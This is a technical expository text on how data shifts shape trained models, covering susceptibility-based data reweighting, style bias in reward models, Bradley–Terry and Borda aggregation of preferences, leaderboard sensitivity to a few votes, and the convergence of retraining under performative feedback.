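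Averaging also gives a finite derivative at a flat minimum, but the linear prediction may be accurate only for very small shifts. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) finds that linear response is exact at a stable equilibrium with an invertible Hessian, but that at a critical point the equilibrium moves as the cube root of the perturbation. The optimum of θ⁴/4 − hθ moves this way as h moves away from 0. With s = 10,000 and κ = 0, the covariance formula predicts that raising h from 0 to 0.001 raises the average θ by 0.068, close to the true rise of 0.062. For h = 0.01, it predicts a rise of 0.68, but the true rise is about 0.21.

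### Sampling near the trained weights

Researchers can't compute these averages exactly for a large network, so they estimate them from samples. The usual method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts at the trained weights and adds random noise to each gradient step. With step size e, an update is

θ → θ − (e/2)(s∇R(θ) + κ(θ − θ₀)) + √e · noise,

where the gradient comes from a small batch of training data and the noise is standard normal.

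The sampler records the observable and the loss on each training example at regular intervals. The susceptibility to extra weight on one example is minus the covariance between the observable and the amount by which that example's loss exceeds the average loss. The susceptibility to a broader shift towards Q is the average of these values over examples from Q. The same set of samples can therefore be used to estimate susceptibilities to many shifts.

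Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the same susceptibilities to choose training data. They arrange them in a matrix with a row for each observable and a column for each example. Applying the matrix's pseudo-inverse to a desired change in the observables gives the smallest reweighting of the data that should produce that change, to first order. They can test the prediction by retraining on the reweighted data.

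### Small language models

Baker and colleagues studied a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. For each head, they measured how the loss varied when only that head's weights changed, and how this variation responded to extra weight on individual tokens. Principal component analysis of the responses separated the model's other heads from its induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. For example, if "the cat" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the". Most of the variation in the responses was common to many heads. Within each layer, the largest component explained more than 95% of the variance, so the finer distinctions came from much smaller components.

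Wang and Murfet tested whether these responses predict the effect of training on different data. They identified the tokens most strongly associated with the induction circuit, multiplied their losses by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each multiplier. Almost no induction heads formed with a multiplier of 0, and the circuit formed earlier with multipliers of 2 and 4. Models trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three induction heads, while models trained on the original data had one or sometimes two.

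The direction therefore matched the prediction, even though removing a class of tokens or quadrupling its weight greatly changes those tokens' contribution to the training loss. The experiment is a weaker test of the linear formula's accuracy, because it doesn't compare a predicted size of response with the measured one.

### Choosing between two rules

Wang and Murfet also studied small transformers that classify strings of brackets. Two rules could classify the training data perfectly. One accepts a string if its brackets are properly nested, and the other accepts it if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data excluded strings that only the counting rule accepts, such as ")(", so a model's accuracy on these strings shows which rule it has learned.

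When two solutions have the same loss, the posterior gives more probability to the one surrounded by more low-loss weights. The local learning coefficient λ measures how fast the volume of these weights shrinks as the permitted excess loss falls. Halving the permitted excess loss divides this volume by about 2^λ. For one weight θ, λ is 1/2 at a quadratic minimum and 1/4 at the flatter minimum of θ⁴. With n examples, the log odds in favour of the solution with the smaller λ grow roughly as the difference in λ times log n.

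Wang and Murfet tried to influence which rule the models learned. They looked for training strings that affected λ differently for the two solutions, used those strings to design two datasets, and trained 100 models on each dataset and on the original data.

| Training data | Predicted effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
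| With extra "almost nested" strings | higher for nesting | higher for nesting, little change for counting | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | higher for counting | lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

All 100 models trained with the extra almost nested strings learned the counting rule, as predicted. The almost equal strings were meant to make the nesting rule more common by making the counting solution less favourable. They did make the nesting rule more common, but by making the nesting solution more favourable instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear approximation may have failed because the change in the data was too large.

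### Removing style bias from a reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on 74,508 pairs of responses, each with one response marked as better. Longer and more heavily formatted responses are often marked as better, so a reward model can learn to prefer them even when they are wrong.

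The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias by rewriting correct and incorrect responses in different styles. The correct response has the longer or more formatted style in Easy comparisons, and the incorrect response does in Hard comparisons. In Normal comparisons, the styles match. The team used the losses on these three groups as observables and chose a reweighting meant to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two. They later tried a more detailed target with fifteen losses, one for each combination of difficulty and subject area.

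The next table gives accuracy after retraining, in per cent, averaged over five random seeds. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark. The last row covers Easy comparisons for prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

| Test | Original weights | Three-loss target | Fifteen-loss target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
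| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |
| Harmless prompts, Easy | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |

The three-loss target reduced the bias unevenly. Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 36.0 percentage points for chat and by only 0.3 for code. The large fall on harmless prompts was a side effect, and Wang and colleagues traced much of it to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse response was a refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. The method had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Restoring their weights to 1 and retraining removed about two-thirds of the fall and left the gain on Hard comparisons about the same.

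The shift was far too large for a linear approximation to be reliable. The weights had a standard deviation of 0.56, and 5.3% of them were negative. Wang and colleagues handled negative weights by swapping the better and worse responses, which isn't equivalent to using a negative weight in the loss. Under the first-order formula, the benchmark losses would change by about as much as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore take only the direction of the reweighting from the theory, and treat the usefulness of reweighting at this strength as an experimental finding.

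The three-loss target and its strength were chosen by trying several options, so the result isn't a pure test of the theory's prediction. RM-Bench was also used both to define the target and to measure the improvement. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but it was consulted when the settings were chosen. Reweighting by response length alone did much worse, so the susceptibilities contained more information than a simple preference for short answers.

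The team reused the three-loss weights to train other models without computing new susceptibilities. Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture and training history. Reuse matters because computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each target also needs a full retraining.

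### Networks trained on physical data

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) studied a shift controlled by a physical quantity. Their 15-million-parameter transformer learned to generate 16 × 16 grids in which occupied cells form a connected path from bottom to top. To produce the training grids, the researchers filled each cell with probability h, then discarded grids without such a path. The training data mixed values of h evenly between 0.35 and 0.6.

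They measured the susceptibility of the model's loss to changes in h. It was negative for h below about 0.475, the middle of the range, and positive above it. It shrank towards zero during training, which they interpreted as the model becoming calibrated across the mixture. To see what helps the model learn about paths, they isolated the contribution from cells that had to be occupied for a path to exist. This contribution was positive throughout and larger for small h, which suggested that the model would learn about paths more effectively from sparser grids.

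Retraining supported this prediction. Models learned to generate connected paths sooner when trained on a mixture weighted towards small h, and more slowly when the mixture was weighted towards large h. The loss and the size of its gradient didn't predict these differences as clearly.

Their other model predicts the motion of colliding particles. The data have no natural parameter like h, so they created one by multiplying the density of each state x by exp(hψ(x)), where ψ is the total collision force. Differentiating the risk with respect to h at h = 0 gives Cov(ψ, ℓ) over the data. The susceptibility is therefore minus the covariance of φ with Cov(ψ, ℓ) over the sampled weights.

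The result depended on the observable. When only the attention heads could vary, the susceptibility changed from positive to negative at about the time the model learned to handle collisions. It stayed flat when all the weights could vary, so an engineer using that observable would have missed the transition.

### Influence that changes during training

The classical influence function gives each example a single score at the end of training. Lee and colleagues show why the score can change along the way. Suppose the distribution over weights is split between two groups, U and V, with probabilities π and 1 − π. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j is then the average covariance within the groups plus

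π(1 − π)(difference in i's mean loss between U and V)(difference in j's mean loss between U and V).

This extra term is largest when the groups are equally likely, and it can reverse the sign of the total covariance. For example, suppose the covariance within each group is 0.01, and in U the mean loss on i is 0.5 higher and the mean loss on j is 0.5 lower. If π is 0.01, the total covariance is about 0.0075, so extra weight on i lowers the loss on j. If π is 0.5, the total is −0.0525, and extra weight on i raises the loss on j.

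Lee and colleagues observed such reversals in a small linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. Early in training, when the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn "sparrow". Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" increased the loss on "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern over time. They also removed examples only during short periods of training, and the effect was largest when the measured influence peaked.

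In the Pythia language models, the influence between tokens in repeated sequences began to grow after about 128 training steps and peaked at around step 30,000. In a small language model, giving repeated sequences extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads much more if the extra weight began when the circuit was starting to form than if it came earlier. The effect of a data shift can therefore depend on when it happens. A susceptibility measured only at the end of training doesn't capture this dependence.

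### How far the prediction extends

The retraining experiments mostly test the direction of a change, so they say less about whether the linear formula gets its size right. For the idealised distribution over weights, there is a limit on the size that holds beyond the linear range. By the argument used for policies with a KL penalty, a shift of share ε moves at most

sε · max|D| / 2

of the probability from some weights to others. The reward-model experiment sampled with s = 300. If the new and old risks differ by up to 1, this bound becomes uninformative once ε reaches 1/150. The probability that actually moves may be much smaller, but nothing in the bound guarantees it.

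The bound also applies only to the distribution near the trained weights, because the term with κ stays centred on θ₀ after the shift. In the two-weight network, samples near a = b = 0.866 give no information about a retrained model that ends at a = b = −0.908. The positive and negative solutions compute the same line in that network, but the bracket experiment shows that solutions with the same training loss can behave very differently elsewhere.

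Wang and Murfet point out that the link between this distribution and ordinary training is an unproven hypothesis. Sampling adds further error because Langevin dynamics with a fixed step size is biased. Wang and colleagues say that the relation between these dynamics and the intended distribution is poorly understood for networks with singular Hessians. They also warn that a good estimate of the susceptibility matrix doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its pseudo-inverse, which determines the reweighting. Adding a ridge penalty to the inversion makes it more reliable, but they didn't test whether this would change their results. Hitchcock and colleagues didn't systematically test how their results depend on the sampler's settings.

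## How does a learned reward depend on which comparisons were collected?

A reward model can rank two answers differently depending on which other answers the raters saw, even if no rater changes an opinion. This happens when raters disagree in ways the model can't represent. The model is trained to predict a rater's choice from a pair of answers, so showing raters a different mix of pairs is a covariate shift. When a model is misspecified, a covariate shift generally moves the optimum.

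### Fitting scores to choices

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer y a score r(y), and the probability that a rater prefers y to z is

σ(r(y) − r(z)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A lead of 1 in score means that raters choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these percentages, because they depend only on the difference between the two scores. Training fits the scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

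*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry model. Every answer has one true utility, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between a rater's biases for two answers follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, disagreement is noise around a shared opinion, so the model doesn't describe raters who fall into camps with opposed views.

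The same model ranks language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Sun and colleagues cite a dataset with 130 models and more than 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 votes per model. But in reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. A reward model has to compute its scores from features of the text, so that a comparison between two answers also affects the scores of others.

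### The weighted Borda score

To isolate the effect of sampling, suppose that data are unlimited and each answer to a prompt can have any score. The two answers in a comparison are drawn independently, and w(z) is the probability of drawing z. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, or ½ if y and z are the same answer. The population risk is then

R(r) = −Σ w(y)w(z)P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

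where the sum runs over all y and z. Its derivative with respect to r(y) is

w(y) Σ w(z)[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)],

where the sum now runs over z only. At a finite optimum the derivative is zero, so for every answer that raters see,

Σ w(z)σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ w(z)P(y ≻ z).

The right-hand side is the weighted Borda score of y, the probability that y beats a randomly drawn rival. The left-hand side is the model's predicted win rate for y. This win rate is the same increasing function of the reward for every answer, so answers with higher Borda scores get higher rewards.

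Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) derived the ranking result in *Distributional Preference Learning* for reward models trained on uniformly sampled pairs. They point out that the result also covers other influences missing from the model's input, such as raters following different instructions.

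If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, one set of scores makes σ(r(y) − r(z)) equal to P(y ≻ z) for every pair. Those scores solve the equation whatever the weights, so the mix of comparisons affects only the sampling error. Developers can check whether the model is correct if they have enough data. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) studies a test for data in which every pair of n items is compared k times. The smallest departure from the model that the test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), the best possible rate.

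A real reward model can't give every answer its own score, and this causes further errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that when rewards are linear in fixed features of the answers, the fitted reward can rank answer A below answer B even if every rater prefers A, because the same parameters must also fit all the other comparisons. This can't happen when each answer has its own score, since an answer that every rater prefers to another also has the higher Borda score.

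### One set of opinions, two rankings

Suppose 50% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 10% rank them A, C, B, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C.

No set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces these three numbers. The odds multiply in this model, so odds of 1.5 for A over B and 9 for B over C imply odds of 13.5 for A over C. With those odds, 93% of raters would prefer A to C, instead of 60%.

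The difference between the Borda scores of A and B is

0.1w(A) + 0.1w(B) − 0.3w(C) = 0.1 − 0.4w(C).

A therefore ranks first when C makes up less than a quarter of the samples, and B ranks first when C makes up more. The next table gives the fitted scores when A and B are sampled equally often.

| Share of C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
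| 10% | 0.555 | 0.495 | 0.247 |
| 20% | 0.560 | 0.540 | 0.084 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.565 | 0.585 | −0.087 |
| 50% | 0.575 | 0.675 | −0.463 |

B gains from comparisons with C because it beats C more often than A does. The rewards change smoothly. Raising C's share from 24% to 26% lowers A's lead over B by only about 0.03, from 0.017 to −0.017. But the same change makes a policy that maximises the reward without a KL penalty switch from always giving A to always giving B.

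It isn't obvious which answer should win. A is the first choice of 60% of raters, but 40% put it last, while only 10% put B last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda's rule favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, which some designers may want. Letting the choice between A and B depend on how often raters happened to see C is harder to defend.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with five people and equal sampling. Three of them prefer blue to red, so blue wins when those are the only options. Green is then added. The three who prefer blue put green last, and the other two put it between red and blue. Red now has 7 pairwise wins and blue has 6, so the fitted reward favours red.

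### Duplicates and extra entrants

Developers can change the weights without meaning to. If they sample uniformly from A, B and C, C's share is a third and B ranks first. If the list also contains one paraphrase each of A and B, C's share falls to a fifth and A ranks first. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of versions in the data may have little to do with what people want.

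Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that places the answers in a geometric space and weights each one by the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer. Near-duplicates then split a weight between them, so adding another barely changes the rewards. The result still depends on how developers measure the distance between answers.

Leaderboards have the same weakness, because a company can choose which models to enter. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that a strategic choice of entrants can raise a model by up to 15 places under the standard Borda count. A harmonic version, which gives 1/k points for k-th place on a voter's ballot, reduces the maximum gain to 8 places.

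### How much average utility is lost?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility this kind of aggregation can lose. They assume each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(ρ(u(x) − u(y))). The larger ρ is, the more reliably users choose the answer they value more. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over populations of users.

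Some distortion is unavoidable. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(ρ/2)(1 + e^(−ρ))/(1 − e^(−ρ)),

even with unlimited users. If users pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, ρ is about 4.6 and this limit is 2.34. To see why, suppose 2.3% of users value answer X at 1 and all other answers at 0, while everyone else values X at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority's choices are only slightly more reliable than a much weaker preference would make them, because probabilities can't exceed 1. With these numbers every comparison splits almost exactly evenly, so the data don't reveal that X has 2.3 times the average utility of any other answer.

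Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a policy on a fitted reward. Without a KL constraint, it chooses the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then be about ρ for large ρ, and is never more than the square of the limit above. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowers the upper bound to twice the limit when users rank all the answers and every rival counts equally. For ρ = 4.6, this reduces the upper bound from 5.5 to 4.7.

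A KL constraint can make the loss much larger when the comparisons come from a distribution other than the reference policy. The following example uses a construction from Gölz and colleagues, with ρ = 4.6.

| Answer | Utility for 95% of users | Utility for 5% of users | Average utility | Win rate against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 5.1% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |

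Suppose users prefer answer X to answer Y about 70% of the time. If a third answer, Z, makes up 97% of the sampled answers, comparisons with Z largely determine the learned rewards, and Y gets a higher reward than X. This does no harm if the policy can choose Z. But if the reference policy almost never produces Z, the KL constraint keeps the policy away from Z while letting it shift freely between X and Y. RLHF then moves the policy towards Y, which has about a quarter of the average utility of X.

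The possible loss grows exponentially with ρ. At ρ = 10, a similar population can produce a 500-fold loss if Z is sampled often enough. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It has the same optimum as RLHF in this setting, so the same bounds apply.

The loss has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. In the A, B, C example, suppose raters see A against C and B against C but almost never A against B. B's fitted reward then exceeds A's by nearly 1.8, although 60% of raters prefer A. Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often.

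These results describe worst cases and don't estimate how much utility real systems lose. Developers often collect comparisons between answers sampled from the model they are about to train, which removes the mismatch in the X, Y, Z example. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can still reach about ρ in that case, but they leave open how large it can get.

They prove a better guarantee for Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit a reward. It finds the policy with the best worst-case win rate against any other policy that satisfies the same KL constraint. Its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable limit, whatever the reference policy or the sampling distribution. In the A, B, C example, with no KL constraint, the resulting policy always chooses A, because A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival and the frequency of each pair doesn't affect the result.

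When preferences form a cycle, so that a majority prefers each answer to the next, Nash learning can spread probability over several answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that this represents disagreement better than RLHF, where small accidents of training may decide which of the tied answers wins. But Halpern and colleagues note that with Nash learning, adding a near-copy of an answer can still change the result, no matter how similar the two are, although adding an exact copy leaves the answer's total probability unchanged.

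### When there is no finite optimum

Halpern and colleagues say that many developers replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. In the A, B, C example, this would put A first for every mix of comparisons. But the Bradley–Terry loss would then have no finite optimum, because A would win every comparison with B and C.

If one of two answers always wins, the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. This loss keeps falling as d grows, so no finite d minimizes it. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) cites the general condition, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. Finite estimates exist exactly when the answers cannot be divided into two groups where one group won every comparison between them. If the two groups were never compared, the data don't determine the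 difference between their scores.

Butler and Whelan check the condition by drawing an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. If every competitor can be reached from every other by following arrows, all the estimates are finite. Otherwise, some fitted probabilities are 0 or 1, or the data don't determine them. They recommend checking before fitting, because the fitting algorithm may otherwise run for a long time while a score grows toward infinity.

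Typical reward-model data don't determine finite scores for individual answers. If each answer appears in only one comparison, every winner is undefeated, so raising its score always lowers the loss. Computing scores from shared features can help, because one set of parameters may be unable to rank every pair correctly. But if a linear reward does rank every pair correctly, scaling up its parameters always lowers the loss, so no finite parameters minimize it.

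The curvature in the β/γ bound has no positive lower limit. The loss has curvature σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) in the lead d, which falls from 0.25 at d = 0 to 0.018 at d = 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a ridge penalty, (λ/2)Σr(y)², to guarantee a unique finite optimum. With this penalty, adding a constant to every score no longer leaves the objective unchanged.

When one of two answers always wins, its reward lead d at the penalised optimum satisfies σ(−d) = λd/2, where λ is the penalty strength. The lead is about 2.1 for λ = 0.1, 3.9 for λ = 0.01 and 5.8 for λ = 0.001. The size of the lead therefore depends on the penalty, and the data determine only which answer leads. If a policy is then optimised for this reward with a KL penalty of strength τ = 1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the winner becomes about 8, 50 or 340 times as likely as the loser.

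Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the penalised rewards still follow the Borda ranking when sampling is uniform. Uneven sampling can make them depart from it, because the same penalty affects the scores of rarely sampled answers more. Multiplying each answer's penalty by its sampling probability restores the Borda ranking.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A single vote can determine whether a finite optimum exists. If one answer wins 99 of 100 comparisons with another, its fitted reward is higher by log 99, or about 4.6. Without the one defeat, the difference is infinite. Single votes have much less effect on a large leaderboard, but they can still change which model is first.

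In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. Trying every subset would take too long, so they used influence functions to estimate how each vote affects the difference between two closely ranked models' scores. They removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, then refitted the ranking model exactly on the remaining votes. The refit confirms every reversal they report, but the search may miss smaller sets of votes.

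Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

| Dataset | Judge | Results removed | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
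| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Human | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | Human | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Human | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Human | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench was the only language-model leaderboard whose top model stayed the same when up to 1% of the votes were removed. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, while visitors to the other sites write their own prompts. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since MT-bench was also robust when a language model was the judge instead. MT-bench also compares only six models, and a larger gap between the top two would make the top model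 on any leaderboard harder to displace.

When two models have close scores, a small change in either score can reverse their ranking. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes, each adding about 0.2 to the curvature of the total loss in its score, for a total of 1,000. Removing one vote moves the score by approximately the difference between the actual and predicted results, divided by 1,000. If the model lost a comparison it had a 95% chance of winning, removing that vote raises its score by about 0.00095. Removing two such votes raises it by about 0.0019, so the model overtakes any rival that led by less than that. Unexpected losses to weak models have the most effect because the prediction was furthest from the result.

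The displacement here is stable and much smaller than the sampling error. With a curvature of 1,000, the standard error of the score is about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. Two models separated by 0.0019 are practically tied, and choosing the wrong one hurts the average user very little if the scores reflect what users value.

Reporting confidence intervals doesn't fully solve the problem. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where the intervals identified a single top model, but removing a small share of votes ended its sole lead. Confidence intervals account only for random variation, whereas removing votes chosen for their effect shifts the score in the same direction each time. In the example, removing the most unexpected 1% of a model's losses and wins can move its score by roughly 0.05 in the chosen direction, and about as much with ten times as many votes.

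The same arithmetic applies to a reward model when two answers have almost equal rewards. The reweighting experiments with susceptibilities used a reward model's dependence on its comparisons to reduce its style bias.

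## What happens when the deployed model itself moves the data?

A deployed model can itself cause the data to shift, whereas the shifts in earlier sections had nothing to do with the model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The higher rate makes default more likely, and the bank then retrains on the resulting defaults. Language-model developers create a similar loop when they collect comparisons of a new model's answers and refit the reward model to them. Whether repeated retraining settles on a model depends largely on how strong this feedback is relative to the curvature of the loss.

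### Performatively stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe the loop with a distribution map, which assigns to each model θ the data distribution D(θ) that results from deploying it. The map has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of models,

W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

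A performatively optimal model minimises the performative risk. A performatively stable model minimises the ordinary risk on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The two can differ because retraining varies θ while holding the data fixed, whereas in the performative risk the data change with θ.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The input x is 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the actual probability of heads is ½ + μx + εθx. The loss is squared error. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the best model without feedback has θ = 0.2. Deploying it raises the actual slope to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, so repeated retraining gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496. These values approach the performatively stable point, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

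The performative risk works out as ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which has its minimum at μ/(1 − 2ε) ≈ 0.333.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads at x = 1 | Actual chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| Performatively stable | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The performatively optimal model's forecasts are too extreme, but they also make the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. If heads stood for loan default, this model would lower its loss partly by making risky applicants even more likely to default.

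### Retraining under weak feedback

Let G(θ) be the model that results from retraining on D(θ). Combining the β/γ bound on displacement with the definition of sensitivity gives

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (β/γ) · W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below γ/β, then ρ = εβ/γ is below 1 and retraining is a contraction, which brings any two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one performatively stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ.

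In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so ρ is 0.2. The distances to 0.25 were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, so each round multiplied the distance by exactly ρ. Convergence is much slower when ρ is close to 1. Cutting the distance by a factor of 100 can take 44 rounds if ρ is 0.9 and about 460 if it is 0.99.

In Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation, applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines to look less risky. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly. The theorem guaranteed convergence for only one of the simulated sensitivities, 0.01.

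The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss isn't convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. In the two-weight network described earlier, people would respond the same way to the positive and negative solutions. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, as squared error is. If the feedback is weak enough, exact retraining converges to unique predictions, or to a small neighbourhood of them when the set of functions the network can represent isn't convex. But the result requires measuring shifts by the χ² divergence, which is infinite when a new model produces inputs that never occurred under the old one.

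### Retraining that never settles

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions is missing. Without curvature, it can fail however weak the feedback is. Suppose the loss is yθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes every y equal to εθ. If θ is positive, y is positive, so retraining sets θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the next retraining sets θ to 1, and θ keeps alternating between −1 and 1 for any positive ε.

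A kink in the loss can have the same effect even when the loss has curvature. Suppose the loss is 40 · max(−1, yθ) + ½(θ − 1)², again with y = εθ, and ε = 0.1. Its gradient jumps where yθ = −1, so no finite β exists. Deploying θ = 2 gives y = 0.2, and retraining then gives θ = −5. Deploying θ = −5 gives y = −0.5, and retraining then gives θ = 2 again.

If the loss is (y − θ)² and y = 1 + εθ, then β equals γ and each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. With ε = 2, starting from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, although −1 is a performatively stable point. With ε = 1, θ grows by 1 each round and there is no performatively stable point.

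There may also be no stable point if the data change abruptly as θ changes. With the same loss, suppose that θ lies between 0 and 1, and that y is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining then makes θ alternate between 0 and 1. Such jumps arise when people act on a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In Wisconsin's public schools, the likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

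A performatively stable point can be hard to find even when it exists. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximate one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. This holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the model, if each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1. Without such limits, the stable point in this linear case is easy to find because it solves a system of linear equations. In the example with ε = 2, solving θ = 1 + 2θ gives θ = −1.

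### How good is a performatively stable model?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that performatively stable and optimal models are close together when the feedback is weak and the curvature is high. Let d be the distance between them, and let L be the most that the loss can change per unit change in a data point. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's average loss is higher by at least (γ/2)d², because of the curvature. Switching to the optimal model's own data moves the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most Lεd. Since the optimal model has the lower performative risk, (γ/2)d² can't exceed Lεd, and therefore

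d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

In the coin example with θ between 0 and 1, L is 2, so the bound is 0.4. The actual distance is 0.083.

This bound can be too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. Let the loss be ½θ² − θz, with θ between −10 and 10, and suppose that deploying θ makes every z equal to 0.75θ. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so it converges to 0. But the performative risk is ½θ² − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is 0 at θ = 0 and −25 at θ = ±10. Although θ = 0 is the best model for the data it produces, every other model has a lower loss on its own data. The distance bound here is 15, but no allowed model is more than 10 away from 0.

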